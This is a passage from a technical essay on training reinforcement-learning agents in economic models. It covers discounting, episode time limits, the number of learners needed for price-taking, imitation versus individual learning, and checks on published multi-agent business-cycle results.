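Small training errors raise average tightness if the program calculates it from the trained firm's own workforce. Tightness is 1.12 when workers and vacancies are 1 per cent too high and 0.60 when they are 1 per cent too low, so it averages 0.86 even though the errors in employment cancel out. Updating the guess of tightness between rounds would offset some of this bias, because firms hire less when they expect a tighter market. In the fully corrected run, the same bias could hide the effect of a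 vacancy cost that is too high, which is only about 0.04.

Training episodes lasted 200 quarters, and with γ = 0.99, rewards after that point carry 13 per cent of the total weight. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a program treats a time limit as a real ending and the agent can't observe the time, the agent learns as if the world might end at random. In an episode of T steps, this apparent risk can be as high as 1 in T at each step if the agent stays in the same state. A risk of 1 in 200 would lower the effective γ from 0.99 to about 0.985. The agent would then hire less, and tightness would settle near 0.77, so this mistake would not produce an overshoot.

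### Runs that would decide the matter

The most direct test is to hold tightness fixed at 0.78 and unemployed income at its benchmark value of about 0.498, let the firm's workforce exceed 1, and train until employment settles. The two accounts imply different results for this test.

| Discount factor | Vacancy cost | Employment if the agent discounts as derived above | Employment if it requires only λc/q |
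|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.268 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.454 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.268 | 0.64 | 1.01 |

The run with γ = 0.90 is the most informative. If Chen and Zhang are right, changing γ should not affect employment, because γ does not appear in λc/q, whereas the derivation above implies that employment should fall by about a third. This run is also less sensitive to imprecise training. At γ = 0.99, choosing employment of 1.01 instead of 0.97 costs the firm less than 0.1 per cent of its profit after hiring costs and interest, so the agent receives almost the same reward for either choice. At γ = 0.90, choosing 1.01 instead of 0.64 costs about 9 per cent of that profit.

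The researcher can also check the hiring condition directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021) makes a similar check for a learning household using the Euler distance, which is zero when the household's choices satisfy the condition for optimal spending over time. The equivalent here is the difference between m, calculated at the trained firm's steady state, and (1/γ − 1 + λ)c/q. Tracking this difference during training would show whether it shrinks towards zero or settles at the value implied by λc/q.

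Explaining the published overshoot would take two more runs. Both would use the original vacancy cost and update tightness between rounds, but one would fix unemployed income during training and the other would let it follow the firm's wage. If tightness settles near 0.78 in the first and near 1.02 in the second, the treatment of unemployed income matters far more than the cost adjustment.

### A checklist for time and discounting

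1. Set γ to 1/(1 + r), with r measured over one simulation step. Rawat notes that economists treat the discount factor as part of an agent's preferences, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers often tune it. If training works only with a lower γ, the cost factor above can restore the steady-state hiring condition, but not necessarily the firm's path towards it.

2. Convert everything when changing the length of a period. The discount rate per period is −ln γ, so 0.99 a quarter becomes 0.99^(1/3), or 0.9967, a month. Output, wages and vacancy costs per period shrink to a third. Probabilities compound, so multiplying them can mislead. Chen's article on fluctuations turns a monthly job-finding rate of 0.142 into a quarterly rate of 0.426, but the chance of finding a job within three months is 1 − 0.858³, or 0.368.

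3. Count the risk of closure once. γ can also stand for the probability that the firm survives to the next period. If 1 per cent of firms close each quarter, either multiply γ by 0.99 or have the simulation close firms at random, but don't do both.

4. Separate real endings from time limits. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, distinguishes termination, caused by the state reached, from truncation, when time runs out. A bankruptcy is a termination, and the value of what follows is zero. At a truncation, the algorithm should add its estimate of the final state's value. With this change, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. If the economic model itself has a final date, the agent should observe the time remaining.

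5. Run longer episodes if the algorithm uses complete returns without estimating the value of the final state. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends simulations past their nominal end until the rewards left out are negligible. With γ = 0.99, an extra 459 steps reduce their weight to below 1 per cent.

6. Let the workforce settle before measuring tightness. Suppose a firm starts with half the labour force and posts the benchmark number of vacancies with tightness fixed at 0.78. After 200 quarters it employs 0.942 instead of 0.967, and dividing its vacancies by one minus its workforce gives only 0.44. Chen's article runs the trained system for 400 steps before collecting results.

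## Reducing influence by adding more agents

Holding market conditions fixed makes a single learner act as a price-taker even though the simulation gives it the whole market. The simulation's designer can instead divide the market among many learners, until none gains much by moving the market. Whether this works depends on how many agents there are, how they learn and how much they differ.

### How influence falls with numbers

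Suppose n equal employers share the labour market of the one-employer example. Each is an nth of the original employer, so the last worker adds 20 − nl to the output of an employer with l workers. The wage is still 2 + L, where L is now total hiring. An employer that hires one more worker pays him the wage and also pays each of its other workers 1 more, so it stops hiring when

20 − nl = 2 + L + l.

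Since the employers are equal, l = L/n, and the condition becomes L = 18/(2 + 1/n).

| Employers | Total workers | Wage | Total profit | Gain to one employer from hiring less while the others act as price-takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 54 | 33% |
| 2 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 51.8 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 8.57 | 10.57 | 44.1 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 8.96 | 10.96 | 40.9 | 0.01% |
| Price-taking | 9 | 11 | 40.5 | None |

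With n employers, the gain in the last column is 1/(n(n + 2)) of the employer's profit, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n². With a hundred employers, it is too small for most learning algorithms to detect. *Competitive Behavior in Market Games* (Duffy, Matros and Temzelides, 2009) reports a similar tendency in laboratory markets with human participants, which came closer to the competitive equilibrium as the number of participants grew.

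The builder has to divide the existing market among more firms, not just add firms to it. If a second employer as large as the original enters and the supply curve stays the same, the two together hire nine workers. That matches the price-taking benchmark for the original market, but price-takers in the enlarged market would hire twelve.

Chen and Zhang's labour market needs more firms to come close to the price-taking outcome. A rough calculation from their parameters, which ignores discounting and holds unemployed workers' income fixed, gives a market tightness of about 0.3 with two firms, 0.7 with ten and 0.8 with a hundred. Price-taking firms would produce a tightness of 0.81 under the same assumptions.

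### Learning from one's own profits or from rivals'

These figures assume that each employer finds its best reply to the others. Employers that instead copy successful rivals can reach the price-taking outcome even when there are only two.

| A hires | B hires | Wage | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 25.92 | 25.92 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 24.30 | 22.68 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 11 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
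| 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 14.58 | 16.20 |

Suppose each employer hires 3.6 workers and A tries 4.5. A's profit falls from 25.92 to 24.30, so if A learns from its own results, it goes back to 3.6. But at 4.5 A earns more than B, because the higher wage reduces B's profit more. If B copies whichever employer earned more, B also moves to 4.5, and total hiring reaches nine. Copying stops there because an employer that tries 5.4 earns less than its rival, and so does one that goes back to 3.6, even though going back raises its own profit.

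Biologists call this a spite effect, where an action harms the one who takes it but harms its competitors more. It leads to price-taking because two employers in the same period face the same wage. Comparing their profits shows which level of hiring is better at that wage, but not how hiring changes the wage. An employer that compares its own profits over time also takes into account the effect of its hiring on the wage.

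*An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) showed the contrast in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. The employer example has the same mathematical form, with 18 − L in place of the price. Vriend used genetic algorithms, which keep a collection of strategies, reproduce the more profitable ones, recombine them and occasionally change them at random. Firms that all drew on one collection, with one strategy per firm, reached the competitive outcome, while firms that each had their own collection and learned only from their own profits reached the Cournot outcome, in which each firm allows for its effect on the price.

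*The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) shows theoretically that if firms imitate success and occasionally experiment, the only long-run outcome is that all of them produce what a price-taker would.

Individual learning does not always lead to the Cournot outcome, however. In *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007) simulated firms that scored each of their strategies by the profit it would have made at the previous period's price. These firms reached the competitive outcome without copying anyone, because the calculation held the price fixed whatever they produced. In *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, Arifovic and Maschek (2006) questioned Vriend's result for individual learning. According to Vallee and Yildizoglu, they objected to his version of the algorithm and his choice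 of costs. Vallee and Yildizoglu's own analysis supports Vriend's contrast between individual and social learning, provided that firms learn from profits they actually received.

The result for imitation is also open to doubt. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, prove that it fails if firms' costs differ even slightly, although the people in their experiments still ended up near the competitive outcome. Such experiments may have been too short. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran one for 1,200 periods and found very competitive behaviour in the first 50, but output then fell below the Cournot level and pairs of participants became almost fully collusive. A builder who stops training early could likewise mistake temporary competitive behaviour for price-taking.

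In *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025), firms switch between imitation and best replies according to past profits. Both the competitive and the Cournot outcomes can last, but a single mistaken switch of rule can move the market from the competitive outcome to the Cournot one. Choosing among learning algorithms by the profits they earn could therefore change the outcome of a simulation.

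### Whether a shared network amounts to copying

Simulations with many agents often use one neural network for all of them to save computation. Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2026) do this in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and liken it to social learning, because whatever one agent discovers is immediately available to similar agents.

Sharing a network only partly resembles copying. It spreads what agents learn, but the outcome depends on which profits the algorithm compares. For two identical employers, the payoffs imply the following results if learning converges.

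| Who tries a change | What the algorithm compares the resulting profit with | Total hiring |
|---|---|---|
| One employer | Its own earlier profit | 7.2 |
| One employer | The other employer's profit in the same period | 9 |
| Both at once | Their own earlier profits | 6 |

Standard algorithms in which each agent explores independently belong in the top row. The shared network pools the agents' experience, but each agent's reward still includes the effect of its own hiring on the wage.

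The middle row applies if the reward is an employer's profit minus its rivals' average profit in the same period. A programmer might subtract that average to reduce noise and unintentionally make the agents price-takers. Hiring an extra worker raises the market wage, which adds the same amount to the employer's wage bill as to its average rival's, so the two increases cancel out in the reward. A programmer could also do this deliberately, but only with employers of equal size, because a larger employer would still gain by holding wages down.

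The bottom row describes methods that change the network itself and then measure the whole group's performance. Because all the agents change their behaviour at once, the employers act as a cartel and hire six workers in total, however many employers there are.

Vriend's firms copied quantities, whereas a network also contains a rule for responding to circumstances. In *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002) studied pairs of firms whose rules set output according to the rival's previous output. When successful rules spread through the population, the firms moved towards collusion unless there was too much noise. Agents that share a network and observe one another's behaviour could in principle also move towards collusion. Brusatin and colleagues' firms followed the market price when several shared a table, but that alone does not show that they were price-takers.

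### A household that moves every price and does no harm

Gabriele and colleagues trained households in a real business cycle model, a standard model in which households decide how much to work and save while technology varies at random. Output is Y = AK^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is 0.36. A household with capital k and labour ℓ starts each period with wealth

wℓ + rk + (1 − δ)k,

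where w = (1 − α)Y/L is the wage, r = αY/K is the return on capital and δ is the share of capital that wears out. The household's reward depends on consumption and leisure.

In one experiment, a single household supplied all the capital and labour, so its choices determined both the wage and the return on capital. It still learned the textbook solution. When capital wore out completely each period, the household learned to consume about the right share of its wealth, 1 − αβ, where α is capital's share of output and β is the discount factor. With β = 0.95, that share is 66 per cent. When capital depreciated by 2.5 per cent each period, the household's choices agreed with those from Dynare, a program economists use to solve such models, and its consumption responded to a technology shock as the textbook model predicts.

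The paper's formula for the labour benchmark appears to swap α and 1 − α. It gives 15.5 per cent of the household's time, while the paper's equations imply 16.3 per cent, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should derive it again.

The household's influence does no harm because the household receives both wages and capital income. When k = K and ℓ = L, these are (1 − α)Y and αY, which add up to Y. In the table, output starts at 100 and capital rises by 1 per cent.

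| Part of income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income at the old return | 36 | 36.36 |
| Loss from the lower return | | −0.231 |
| Wages at the old wage | 64 | 64 |
| Gain from the higher wage | | +0.230 |
| Total | 100 | 100.359 |

When the household adds capital, it earns a lower return on all its capital but a higher wage. The loss and gain are almost exactly equal, and the difference disappears as the change gets smaller. The household therefore has the same incentive to save as a price-taker, and its best choice when it accounts for its full effect on prices coincides with the competitive equilibrium. Matching the textbook model shows that the algorithm can solve the household's problem, but provides no evidence that the household takes prices as given.

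The cancellation depends on the household receiving both the payments to labour and the payments to capital, and on constant returns to scale, under which those payments add up to all of output. Chen and Zhang's firm pays the wage but does not receive it, so it keeps whatever it gains by lowering the wage.

### When households differ

With several households, let K and L be averages. If household i saves one more unit, the resulting change in prices alters its income by the following fraction of the return on that unit:

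(1 − α)/n × (ℓᵢ/L − kᵢ/K).

Extra saving by a large household lowers the return on capital and raises the wage. A household with more than its share of capital loses more from the lower return than it gains from the higher wage, so it has a reason to save less than a price-taker would, while one that depends mainly on wages has a reason to save more.

| Number of households | Capital relative to average | Labour relative to average | Change in the return on extra saving |
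|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +16% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.6% |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −3.2% |

Going from one household to two identical ones changes nothing, so adding agents does not always bring a simulation closer to the competitive outcome. If the second household differs from the first, the price effects no longer cancel, and adding more households then shrinks those effects.

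Gabriele and colleagues next trained 20 households in the Krusell–Smith model, where households start out identical but face separate spells of unemployment. They report that, as in the original model, next period's capital was almost a straight-line function of current capital and households consumed a larger share of their wealth when they were poor. They also report similar wealth inequality, with a Gini index (0 when everyone has the same wealth) of 0.18, compared with 0.25 in the original.

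None of these tests isolates price-taking. Only 2.5 per cent of capital wears out each period, so next period's capital is close to the current amount under almost any settled policy, and plotting one against the other easily gives a straight line. Gabriele and colleagues also report in an appendix that the Gini index ranged from 0.17 to 0.4 across training runs.

The level of capital is a more demanding test, and the agreement there is poor. Ignoring shocks, the stated discount factor of 0.95 implies average capital of about 11, but the trained households held about 25. The program may have used a different discount factor, because the reported discounted reward is slightly below 100. Households consuming 2.7 a period, as these did, would accumulate about 20 with a factor of 0.95 and about 99 with a factor of 0.99. But a factor of 0.99 implies capital of about 39, so neither value explains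 the capital they held.

The best reason to expect near price-taking here is each household's small influence on prices, not the match with Krusell and Smith. That reason is weaker in the experiments with unequal returns on capital. In one of them, three of the 20 households earned the highest return and the Gini index rose to 0.61. If three such households owned 90 per cent of the effective capital in equal shares, each would lose about 16 per cent of the return on extra saving through its own effect on prices, as much as the richer of two households loses in the table. The builder should check the largest agent's share of the market as well as the number of agents.

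### The costs of training many agents

Training many agents can be practical in a small model. Gabriele and colleagues trained 529 households in about two hours on a single processor, using roughly 50 million steps. A slower simulator would multiply that time. In the employer example, it takes 50 employers to come within 1 per cent of price-taking employment, whereas mean-field iteration reaches it with one learner.

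Learning together can also be unstable. *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) notes that each learner makes the environment change for the others. In Gabriele and colleagues' larger populations, DDPG, the algorithm Chen and Zhang used, failed to learn reliably, while Soft Actor-Critic continued to perform well. Gabriele and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved in general that independent learners will converge to a mean-field equilibrium.

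The employer example shows how adding agents can slow learning. If every employer switches at once to its best reply to the others' previous hiring, each round reverses the error and multiplies its size by (n − 1)/(n + 2). This factor is 0.25 with two employers and 0.97 with a hundred, so with a hundred, about three-quarters of the error remains after ten rounds. Without the diminishing returns in this example, the swings could grow. Vallee and Yildizoglu report that under standard assumptions this kind of adjustment is unstable with three or more firms. Smaller adjustments help but lengthen training.

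Several learners may jointly restrict hiring, which a single price-taker cannot do. Adding agents can help, as it did in Dawid and colleagues' pricing markets, but it is not guaranteed to, because a cartel in the employer example hires six workers in total however many employers there are.

The test proposed earlier for Brusatin and colleagues' learners, retraining one agent while the others stay frozen, would reveal such restraint. Suppose ten employers have settled on 0.6 workers each, the cartel's total of six. The retrained employer should expand to 1.05 workers and raise its profit by more than a fifth. If the ten had instead settled on about 0.86 workers each, the outcome for independent employers, retraining would change nothing.
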